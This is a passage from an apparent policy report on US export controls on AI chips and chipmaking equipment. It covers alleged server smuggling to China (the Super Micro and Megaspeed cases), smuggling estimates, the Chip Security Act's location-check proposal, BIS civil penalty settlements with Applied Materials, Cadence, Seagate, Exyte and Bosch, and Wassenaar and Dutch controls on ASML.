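In March 2026, the Justice Department announced a much larger case in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The press release does not name the company, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) identifies the defendants as associates of Super Micro.

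According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be the end user. A logistics firm allegedly repackaged the servers and sent them on to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly gave the manufacturer false documents so that its compliance staff would approve the orders.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Super Micro, which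 is not a defendant, fired Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang.

The manufacturer appears to have followed some of the guidance. It audited the sites where the buyer was supposedly storing its servers in August 2025, three months after BIS recommended site visits. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled those sites with thousands of non-working replicas, and that Sun helped set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The real servers had allegedly already gone to China.

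A question about electricity might have been harder to evade, because replicas draw no power. At very roughly $300,000 to $500,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,000 servers, which would need at least 70 megawatts to run. It was also odd for a cloud company to store so many servers, since AI chips lose value quickly and generate no revenue while unused. BIS's list has no red flag for servers left unused after delivery, because it mainly covers what a seller can check beforehand.

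Better questions might still have achieved little if the allegations about Liaw are true. The guidance assumes that the seller wants to know who its customer is. A compliance team is in a much weaker position if a senior executive in charge of business development is helping the customer deceive the team.

A message in the indictment suggests that one of BIS's binding rules may have affected the timing. Fortune (2026) reports that Liaw offered an executive 512 B200s by February and added, "Let us run fast before May 13!" May 13, 2025 was 120 days after BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave companies 120 days to comply with most of its provisions. The official deadline was May 15 because BIS counted from publication, but Liaw was probably thinking of that rule. Shipping the servers to China without a license was already illegal, but the rule would also have required a license for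 the initial sale to Southeast Asia.

Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and the timing fits a rush to beat the deadline. If there was such a rush, the months of notice that BIS gave honest firms also helped the smugglers.

The threat of prosecution doesn't seem to have stopped the scheme either. In March 2025, according to the indictment, the executive sent Liaw an article about accused chip smugglers and said he was very concerned. That August, a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests. Liaw allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and kept working with Chang and Sun. People who carry on after reading about arrests are unlikely to stop because of a list of warning signs. The guidance can affect them only indirectly, by helping honest suppliers refuse their orders.

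Other governments are pursuing server cases too. Prior (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over an alleged export scheme, and Singapore has also brought prosecutions.

### Megaspeed

Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company, shortly after investigators asked about it. The Commerce Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), dated November 16, gives the timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

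Nvidia had received both the general guidance and the request for records by the time it stopped selling. The request seems more likely to have influenced Nvidia, since it named a suspicious customer instead of describing such customers in general. The request had an effect similar to that of the advisory "red flag" letter that IFP had proposed for the H20. But Nvidia's refusal to sell does not bind a reseller that already has servers in stock.

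The agencies issued their statement because of a dispute over their handling of the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after one of Nvidia's lawyers intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) instead attributes the pause to the Justice Department. The agencies said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, and presented the change as an ordinary handover to criminal investigators.

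Both accounts could be partly true. A regulator often pauses its inquiry when prosecutors take over, and a lawyer can complain at about the same time. The official timeline does not include the date of the handover, so it does not show whether the complaint came first. Senator Maria Cantwell has also challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

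On December 8, 2026, a court unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive, acting on Megaspeed's behalf, had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). Ehsan (2026), in *The DOJ Widens Nvidia Case By Charging Ex Super Micro Employees*, describes the executive as a new defendant in the $2.5 billion case and notes that neither Super Micro nor Nvidia faces charges. Megaspeed does not appear to have been charged, and the allegations against the executive are untested.

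The length of the investigation also matters to other sellers. Commerce had suspicions in 2024, but the first charges became public about two years later. Investigators have good reasons for secrecy, since a public warning might lead a suspect to destroy evidence. But in the meantime, a distributor could follow every step in the guidance and still not know that BIS was investigating its customer.

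### How many chips reach China illegally?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because CNAS relied largely on press reports about smugglers and their deals. These reports show that a trade exists, but journalists may hear about half of all shipments or only one in fifty.

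The Financial Times tried a narrower count in July 2025. From sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved, it concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had sold in China over three months. It found servers with eight B200s selling for about $489,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy

1,000,000,000 ÷ 489,000 ≈ 2,045 servers,

or about 16,000 chips. The three months included the weeks after BIS issued its red flags, so the guidance clearly did not end the trade at once. Some of those chips must have left their original sellers earlier, however.

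Epoch AI, a research group, estimated smuggling for the whole period through 2025, considering both the diversion of servers from their declared buyers and the resale of chips inside China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This can't be compared directly with the CNAS figure, which counts chips and covers one year. Both estimates are consistent with substantial smuggling, but neither is precise enough to show whether it fell after May 2025.

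Nvidia has been more skeptical. Its co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and that the company's largest systems were too heavy to smuggle easily. Hsu's guilty plea that October and Sun's a year later make the first claim very hard to defend. The second is fair for rack-sized systems, which weigh more than a ton, but the court cases mostly concern single chips and ordinary servers.

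Prosecuted cases account for only part of the estimated total. If everything in the $2.5 billion case went to China, it would amount to roughly 65,000 to 90,000 H100 equivalents, depending on the mix of chips. Operation Gatekeeper adds about 5,000. Together, the two cases equal 11 to 15 percent of Epoch's median estimate, and much of that diversion is still only alleged.

The number of criminal cases is an even worse measure of whether sellers comply. The alleged server scheme began around October 2023, and the charges became public in March 2026, so a rise in indictments this year may reflect more smuggling in 2024 or better investigations since. Criminal cases also contain almost no information about the orders that cautious sellers turned away, and the guidance would have had its main effect on those orders.

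Measuring that effect would require something like a sample of suspicious orders from before and after May 2025, with a record of what each seller did. BIS could perhaps collect this from large distributors, but it has published no such data.

### The Chip Security bill

Some members of Congress want to rely less on sellers' judgment. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a product had been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable".

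One such mechanism would use the time a chip takes to answer a message. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose that a trusted server in Singapore sends a challenge to a chip declared to be in Johor, just across the border, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the signed reply comes back within 2 milliseconds, the message took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is no more than 200 kilometers from Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers away, and a chip there would need at least

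2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds.

Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer, so to fake a nearer location a smuggler would have to extract the key or tamper with the chip in some other way. The method is less conclusive near China's borders. In northern Vietnam, for instance, a circle large enough to allow for ordinary network delays could easily include Chinese territory. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not respond, which would at least give the seller a reason to ask why.

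Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building secret access or a "kill switch" into chips would create a weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Foreign customers might also trust American chips less. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained such features, citing American proposals for tracking chips.

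This is a strong argument against a switch that lets an outsider disable a chip, but a weaker one against location checks, which only require the chip to respond to a query. Still, any added software can have flaws, and some operators have good reason to keep sensitive machines off the internet.

Supporters can answer a second objection, that the technology isn't ready, by pointing to Nvidia. The company confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software to show which country a chip is operating in, partly by measuring communication delays. That makes a legal requirement look feasible for at least the newest chips. Installation is currently voluntary, though, so a buyer that intends to send its servers to China can decline to install the software.

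The bill might also require less than its supporters hope. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the Commerce Department would choose among about four kinds of mechanism, one of which is periodic on-site audits. She worries that predictable audits would give operators time to hide what they had done, and argues for inspections at random or on very short notice. The server case supports her, since replicas were allegedly prepared for visits by both the manufacturer and the Commerce Department. If the department chose audits alone, it would be requiring a check that smugglers may already have learned to defeat.

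For honest sellers, a mandatory mechanism could be more predictable than the red flags, because a chip either responds from the right place or doesn't. But Commerce would first have to choose the mechanism and decide what sellers must do when a chip stops responding. Sellers would still need to investigate who owns and uses the chips, since a chip that has never left Johor may belong to a Chinese company or be rented to one.

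The Chip Security Act is in the same year-end defense bill as the AI Overwatch Act. Congress was on track to pass the controls within days, with bipartisan support, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the final version keeps the March version's one-year deadline and becomes law this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

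## Civil penalties for semiconductor exports: Applied Materials, Cadence, Seagate and Exyte

People accused of smuggling AI servers mostly face criminal charges. When an established company breaks the export rules, BIS more often brings a civil case, and the company usually settles. Since 2023, BIS has settled with Seagate over disk drives, Cadence over chip-design tools, Exyte over factory parts and Applied Materials over chipmaking machines. All four companies admitted the conduct. The settlements are unusually detailed, and in several BIS quotes internal emails.

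### How BIS sets a penalty

Congress capped the civil penalty for each violation at a set sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The set sum rises with inflation and was $374,474 in 2025. Because the cap applies to each violation, even a small sale can carry a large penalty. One charge in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* concerns two flowmeters worth a total of $993, for which BIS could have imposed a penalty of $374,474.

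Below the cap, BIS follows penalty guidelines in a supplement to the EAR. The starting figure depends on whether BIS considers the case "egregious" and whether the company reported itself:

| | The company reported it | BIS learned of it another way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | Up to half the transaction's value | Up to the full value |
| Egregious case | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

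BIS then raises or lowers this figure. Willful or reckless conduct, the involvement of senior managers and harm to national security count against a company. Cooperation, prompt fixes to its compliance program and evidence that BIS would have granted a license count in its favor. BIS has wide discretion over how to weigh each factor. The decision to call a case egregious usually matters most, because it at least doubles the ceiling.

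Some of this system began as advice in policy memos from 2022 to 2024, in which BIS officials promised to resolve minor cases quickly and save the agency's resources for serious ones. According to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, BIS announced in 2023 that deliberately failing to report a significant violation would count against a company. BIS wrote these policies into the EAR in September 2024, and the law firm Steptoe concluded that they now have the force of law. But a company still can't hold BIS to a particular penalty, because the guidelines give only upper limits.

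BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. A company under a denial order may not take part in any deal involving goods, software or technology exported from the United States under the EAR, and nobody may export such items to it. For a company that depends on exports, this could be worse than a fine. In settlements, BIS often suspends the denial order, so it takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement terms.

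### Applied Materials and the detour through South Korea

Applied Materials, a California company, is one of the world's largest makers of chipmaking equipment. Its plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, produces ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, bought 180 of the company's tools between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion.

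According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company began planning in spring 2020 to finish some implanters in South Korea, in case BIS restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. On September 25, BIS sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a license for many sales to SMIC. The next day, a managing director told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

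Applied Materials sought licenses to ship directly from Massachusetts. But it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending, costing Applied more than $1 billion a year. From March 2021, it sent partly built machines and the parts needed to finish them to its Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary assembled and tested the machines, then shipped them to SMIC without a license.

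The company's trade-compliance staff thought this was legal. A foreign-made product can fall outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than 25 percent of it. The staff reasoned that the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the machines and so made them foreign. They drew up a checklist that relied heavily on hours of labor and set the company's computer system to block shipments to SMIC until someone confirmed the checklist was satisfied.

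Substantial transformation is a customs-law test for deciding which tariffs apply, and it does not appear in the EAR. BIS concluded that the machines remained American because Applied Materials had started building them in Massachusetts to fill SMIC's orders and had sent nearly all the remaining parts from there. Some modules were only stored in Korea.

In February 2026, Applied Materials settled 56 charges covering equipment worth $126,250,150. It agreed to pay twice the equipment's value, $252,500,300, which is the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the agency's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The earliest charge concerns a machine that the company tried to ship in November 2020, before SMIC was on the Entity List. Only the letter required a license for that machine, but BIS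 applied the same penalty rate to it as to the other equipment.

This is a surprisingly heavy penalty for what BIS describes as a misunderstanding. BIS did not charge the company with acting with knowledge of a violation. Under the guidelines, a penalty can start at the maximum only if the case is egregious and the company did not report it. BIS did not explain in its order why it set the penalty so high. The letter was probably a major factor, because Applied Materials had received a direct warning about this customer and responded by speeding up a plan to keep supplying it. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes the evidence as showing "active evasion", but also reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action.

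The settlement also requires two internal audits of the company's sales of chipmaking equipment to China, one for 2026 and one for 2027. The audits must largely follow a sample checklist on the BIS website, which makes that guidance binding on this company. If the audits find possible violations, Applied Materials must give BIS the records. BIS also imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it on condition that the company pays the penalty and completes the audits on time. Applied Materials earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad, so it has a strong incentive to meet those deadlines. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company.

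### Would an advisory opinion have prevented it?

BIS does not mention in its order that Applied Materials ever asked whether its theory was right. The company had time to ask, since it discussed the Korean plan for almost a year before the first shipment. The EAR give BIS 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion, although answers can take longer. Applied Materials also knew the agency well, having applied for more than 1,100 licenses.

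Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) points out that the EAR define neither "U.S. origin" nor "foreign made". Much of the industry used the substantial transformation test to fill the gap, and BIS had published very little about it.

If Applied Materials had asked, BIS would almost certainly have said that the machines needed a license, because a Korean assembly line set up for one restricted customer would have defeated the purpose of its letter. Applied Materials could then have avoided the penalty by waiting for its licenses, but it might have lost the sales. A company has little reason to ask if it expects the answer to be no and can keep selling while the law is in doubt. Shipping after a negative answer would also have been much riskier, since a knowing violation can be a crime.

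An advisory opinion would probably have prevented the violations, but the commercial pressure that led Applied Materials to turn to Korea also discouraged it from asking for one. Published guidance would have been more useful because BIS could have issued it without a request, and it would also have reached other manufacturers that relied on the same test.

The settlement clarifies the law only a little. BIS wrote that assembly abroad does not make a product foreign if it involves "little or no" foreign parts shipped from outside the United States. A manufacturer that starts a machine in Massachusetts and adds 40 percent Korean parts in Korea still can't tell whether BIS would consider the machine foreign. ArentFox Schiff also finds that the case leaves significant questions about products assembled abroad from American components. Fenwick advises exporters to be careful even with legally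 defensible arguments when the government clearly wants to prevent the conduct.

### Exyte's flowmeters

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds chip factories, made a simpler mistake. Between March 2021 and March 2022, its Shanghai subsidiary helped SMIC's Beijing company obtain 884 items for a factory, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters. The items were classified as EAR99, which means they were subject to the EAR but not on its control list. Such items usually need no license, but these did because SMIC's Beijing company was on the Entity List.

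Exyte's subsidiary knew who the buyer was but did not realize that American law could require a license when a distributor in China delivered goods to a customer there. BIS blamed Exyte's compliance program, which did not properly cover sales by local suppliers.

When Exyte learned of the transfers, it investigated, reported them to BIS and improved its compliance program. BIS settled with the company in December 2025 for $1.5 million over goods worth $2.85 million, and required no audits. Arnold & Porter (2026) put the maximum penalty at $5.7 million, twice the total value of the goods. Calculating the maximum separately for each of the 13 charges gives about $8.4 million, because ten of them involve sales so small that the fixed maximum per violation applies instead of twice the value.

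### Cadence and the customer on a military campus

Cadence, another California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. From 2015 to 2020, its Chinese subsidiary supplied a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), an alias for the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put this military university on the Entity List in February 2015 because of its supercomputers. BIS counted 56 illegal sales and loans, worth about $45.3 million.

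The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists many warning signs. CSCC's listed address did not exist, but it closely resembled one on the university's campus. An employee warned colleagues to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive". One of the technicians who installed equipment on the campus described it as a "military based campus". In April 2020, a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. Cadence made another $15.6 million in exports to CSCC after that discussion.

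In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that the deals involved no forbidden user. This was one of the precautions that BIS later recommended to sellers of AI servers. Such a letter was of little use because CSCC was hiding its identity. Cadence's salespeople and technicians had better information but did not pass it on to compliance staff. Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* adds that Cadence had only one export control officer at the time and that some employees earned sales commissions.

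A change in BIS's binding controls on military users led Cadence's American lawyers to introduce stricter checks. They found the red flags around September 2020 and stopped the sales to CSCC. But Cadence then transferred CSCC's software and chip designs to Phytium, a Chinese chip company that Cadence employees called "the same customer". BIS charged the transfer under General Prohibition 10, which it also cited in its warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. In the Cadence case, though, it had the company's own emails as evidence.

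Three further charges concern Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, which downloaded Cadence software after BIS had put them on the Entity List. Cadence had procedures for cutting off such customers, but gaps in its systems allowed the downloads. The three companies did not get the keys needed to unlock most of the software.

In July 2025, Cadence agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million and two internal audits. It also agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy in a Department of Justice case, with a criminal fine of about $118 million. Each agency suspended part of its penalty, bringing the combined total to just over $140 million, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

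BIS seems to have started from the legal maximum when it set Cadence's civil penalty. The maximums for the 61 charges add up to $100.33 million, if the set sum applies to the five charges with no stated value. The penalty is 95 percent of that total, to within $1,000. BIS apparently took 5 percent off the maximum for Cadence, which pleaded guilty to a crime, and nothing off for Applied Materials, which faced no criminal charge.

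### Seagate reads the rule differently

In August 2020, BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule for Huawei. A seller now needed a license to supply Huawei with a foreign-made product if the factory's essential equipment was made with certain American technology. Seagate, which made hard drives mostly in Asia, thought it had to consider only the last stage of manufacturing, but BIS had written in the notice publishing the rule that equipment used in any stage counted as essential.

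Only two other companies could make hard drives, and both promptly stopped selling them to Huawei. That September, Seagate's chief financial officer said he saw no particular restriction on continuing. Seagate became Huawei's only supplier, and its revenue from Huawei rose from under $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. In January 2021, a supplier of some of Seagate's manufacturing equipment warned Seagate in writing that using the equipment could trigger the license requirement, but Seagate kept shipping to Huawei for another eight months.

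The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* covers 429 violations involving 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. In April 2023, Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in quarterly installments over five years. It also accepted several years of audits and a five-year suspended denial order. The penalty was more than twice Seagate's estimated profit on the sales, according to the bureau's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023).

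The two competitors faced the same new rule at the same time as Seagate and stopped selling without waiting for a penalty, which suggests the rule was clear enough to follow. They may also simply have been cautious, since a company that stops selling can't violate the rule even if it has misunderstood it. Seagate took the business they gave up.

### Comparing the penalties

Bosch is a useful fifth case because the company reported itself and the sums were large. From September 2020 to September 2024, the German engineering group shipped tiny motion and pressure sensors and related software to Huawei without a license (Evertiq, 2026). The sales were worth $72 million, and Bosch is to pay a $36 million penalty (Morales, 2026). Holland & Knight (2026) describe the violations as non-willful and report that BIS halved its penalty because Bosch disclosed them and cooperated. The Justice Department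 declined to prosecute.

| Company and date of settlement | Penalty | Share of transaction value | Share of legal maximum | Years since last violation | Did the company report itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, April 2023 | $300 million | 27% | At most 14% | 1.6 | Not stated |
| Cadence, July 2025 | $95.3 million, plus a criminal fine | 210% | 95% | 3.6 | Not stated |
| Exyte, December 2025 | $1.5 million | 53% | 18% | 3.7 | Yes |
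| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $252.5 million | 200% | 100% | 3.6 | Not stated |
| Bosch, June 2026 | $36 million | 50% | At most 25% | 1.8 | Yes |

(For Seagate and Bosch, the maximum is at least twice the total value, and it would be higher if some shipments were small.)

Of the four companies, Seagate paid the largest penalty in dollars but the smallest as a share of the sales at issue. At the rate BIS applied to Applied Materials, its penalty would have been $2.2 billion. Seagate also had a clearer warning about its legal theory, because a supplier had told it in writing about the rule it misread. The change of administration probably explains part of the difference. A company that used the Seagate case to estimate its own risk in 2024 would have guessed far too low.

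Exyte and Bosch both paid about half the value of their sales, the maximum under the guidelines for an ordinary case that a company reports itself. Even this pattern is recent. In November 2024, BIS fined the American foundry GlobalFoundries $500,000 for 74 shipments worth $17.1 million to a Chinese company linked to SMIC. GlobalFoundries had also reported itself, but its fine was about 3 percent of the shipments' value.

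### Does it pay to confess?

The guidelines give a company a financial reason to disclose a violation, but not always a strong one. A company with the same $72 million in unlicensed sales as Bosch can expect to pay up to $36 million if it discloses them. If it stays silent and BIS finds out, the ceiling is $72 million in an ordinary case, or at least $144 million in an egregious one. Assuming BIS charges the full amount each time, disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of getting caught is above 50 percent in the ordinary case, or 25 percent in the egregious one. BIS treats deliberate silence as an aggravating factor, which makes the higher ceiling of at least $144 million more likely to apply.

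The case for self-reporting is stronger for small or harmless violations because BIS usually doesn't fine companies that report them. The law firm Winston & Strawn noted in 2016 that fewer than 3 percent of self-disclosures had led to a civil penalty. Exyte was fined even though it reported itself. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke sees its settlement as confirmation that BIS will fine even self-reporting companies when a case involves semiconductors or the Entity List, and warns that more such cases could lead companies to handle problems without reporting them.

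Some evidence suggests that the policy memos worked before BIS turned them into regulations. In the year after BIS introduced some of the changes, disclosures of more serious violations rose by 30 percent and companies sent in 20 percent more tips about other parties, according to BIS's own figures, cited in Export Compliance Daily (2024). Firms had reason to respond to the memos because the officials who wrote them also decided the penalties. But BIS had also imposed sweeping new controls on Russia in 2022, so there were probably more violations to report.

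### How much can BIS investigate?

The chance that BIS catches a violation depends partly on the agency's size. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 to cover rulemaking, licensing and enforcement. BIS has stationed only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and for years one officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In the early 2020s, the agency carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, in which officials visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. For comparison, Seagate alone sent Huawei 7.4 million drives in just over 13 months.

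BIS has asked for more money. David Peters, who runs its enforcement arm, told Congress in February 2026 about a proposed 123 percent budget increase for that year, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). A larger budget would not lead to more cases right away, because BIS would have to train new agents and investigations take years.

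In its November statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce Department counted 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, or about three investigations a year. It also reported an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties over the Biden administration. That can't refer to total penalties, because Seagate's $300 million penalty dates from the Biden years and eighteen times that amount is $5.4 billion, while the four later settlements in the table total about $385 million. The figure may describe an average or leave out Seagate, but the department did not explain it.

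CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have grown, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. This combination is bad for companies like Exyte, which broke a rule because nobody there knew it applied. A training session costs much less than an investigation and can prevent the violation.

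### Do the penalties deter?

These cases provide little evidence about deterrence so far, mainly because of their timing. BIS announced the Seagate penalty in April 2023, after Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials had already committed their violations. Of the five companies in the table, only Bosch could have learned from an earlier case there. It kept shipping to Huawei, which was also Seagate's customer, for about 17 months after the Seagate settlement. But if a company doesn't know it is violating the rules, a large penalty against another company can at most persuade it to check.

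For a company that does weigh the risks, the newer penalties should be much more effective. Seagate paid a little over twice its estimated profit, so breaking the rule would have paid, on average, for any company that put its chance of getting caught below about half. If Applied Materials made a profit of 30 percent on its sales to SMIC, or about $38 million, it paid almost seven times its gain. A company in that position would come out ahead only if it put the chance below 15 percent. (These figures leave out legal fees, audits and the threat of a denial order, all of which make a violation less attractive.)

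By imposing the maximum penalty for a mistake, BIS may have weakened the deterrent against worse conduct. If a company that misreads the rules pays 100 percent of the maximum and one that ignores obvious red flags pays 95 percent, the civil penalty gives companies little extra reason to avoid ignoring them. The threat of prosecution has to provide that reason, and Cadence did pay more in total, relative to its sales, when its criminal fine is included.

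None of these companies designs AI chips. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have fined any AI chip designer over exports of those chips. It has penalized companies elsewhere in the semiconductor industry, including Bosch and the power-chip maker Alpha and Omega Semiconductor. The foundry TSMC may still face a penalty for the dies that ended up with Huawei.

The lack of a case could mean that Nvidia and AMD have followed the rules, which would fit their many dealings with BIS and how much business they could lose. It could also reflect how long investigations take. BIS began controlling AI chips in October 2022, and three of the five settlements came more than three and a half years after the last violation. At that pace, a case over AI chips sold in 2023 would only now be reaching a settlement.

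## Commitments between states and national law: Wassenaar, the European Union, Singapore and Malaysia

BIS has few officers abroad, so it relies on other governments to let it inspect buyers, to seize shipments and to control machines that American companies don't make. Those governments have their own binding rules and advice. They also make commitments to each other, but these bind only states, so an exporter can't break them.

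### A shared list without a treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 countries that coordinate their controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members include the United States, Japan, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The members decide by consensus which goods to put on their control lists, and usually update the lists each December.

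The commitment is political, so a government that approves a sale its partners would have refused may annoy them but does not break a treaty. Each member writes the lists into its own law, decides which licenses to grant and sets its own penalties.

The Wassenaar lists still mattered a great deal to firms because many governments copied them. The EU puts them into a binding annex, and Singapore and Malaysia model their own lists on them without being members. Exporters could therefore expect roughly the same classification in Rotterdam and Singapore. They could also anticipate changes, which took months of negotiation and then national legislation.

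For AI chips, the shared list was out of date. It had no equivalent of 3A090, and its main test for computers counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The limit is 70 trillion such operations per second, after multiplying the rate of a chip like Nvidia's by 0.9. Two servers with eight chips each score very differently:

H100: 8 × 34 × 0.9 ≈ 245

H20: 8 × 1 × 0.9 ≈ 7

AI work mostly uses much shorter numbers, so the test misses what makes the H20 valuable.

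Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block an update to its control lists, and after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia had a strong reason to block controls on technology its army wanted. The arrangement was already poorly suited to controls on China, because its founding document says it is not directed against any state or group of states.

Governments therefore acted separately. The United States issued its chip rule in October 2022. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September. In 2024, Britain, France, Canada and others adopted overlapping national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology. In September 2024, BIS let exporters send many of these items without a license to countries with matching controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the American list.

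Firms no longer had a common timetable. From November 2023, for example, some Chinese factories could not get the Dutch-made NXT:1980i lithography machine without an American license, but the Dutch government did not require its own license for that machine until September 2024.

### ASML, before and after a license requirement

ASML, the Dutch company that makes the NXT:1980i, is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits on chips. EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list, so ASML always needed a Dutch license to export them. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government had granted a license to export one to a Chinese customer in 2018, then let the license expire under American pressure. The government did not change any rule or announce a refusal, but ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

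The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines were mostly not on the list. In 2022 American officials pressed the Dutch to restrict them, and in January 2023 the two governments and Japan reached an understanding but did not publish its text. The Dutch trade minister told parliament in March that controls were coming. The government published the rule on June 30, and from September 1 it required a license to export the NXT:2000i and newer models.

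ASML kept selling to China in the meantime. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third. The company said it was filling old orders, mostly for less advanced machines, while customers elsewhere delayed theirs. That is plausible, but Chinese buyers also had about eight months' warning and good reason to want early delivery.

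Once the rule took effect, ASML applied for licenses and received some that allowed shipments until the end of the year. Bloomberg reported that American officials asked the company to cancel some deliveries immediately, before those licenses ran out, and that ASML did so. On January 1, 2024, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a license for two of its best DUV models, affecting a small number of Chinese customers.

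It is hard to say whether the request or the revocation stopped those machines. ASML was free to refuse the American request, but it builds some of its light sources in California and needs the goodwill of both governments for future licenses. ASML resembles the firms that Parrillo found most likely to follow guidance.

The legal form mattered more to ASML's position with its customers. A company usually has a good excuse under the contract if it can't deliver because its government has revoked a license. The excuse is much weaker if the company cancels because a foreign official asked it to by phone, and in China the company may also face a claim under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

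ASML's business in China also continued under the license requirement. China accounted for about 36 percent of its total sales in 2024, mostly from machines that were still allowed. When the Dutch government took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and 1980i that September, ASML called the change technical, since it would now apply for licenses from the Dutch government instead of the US government.

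### The European Union: knowing and suspecting

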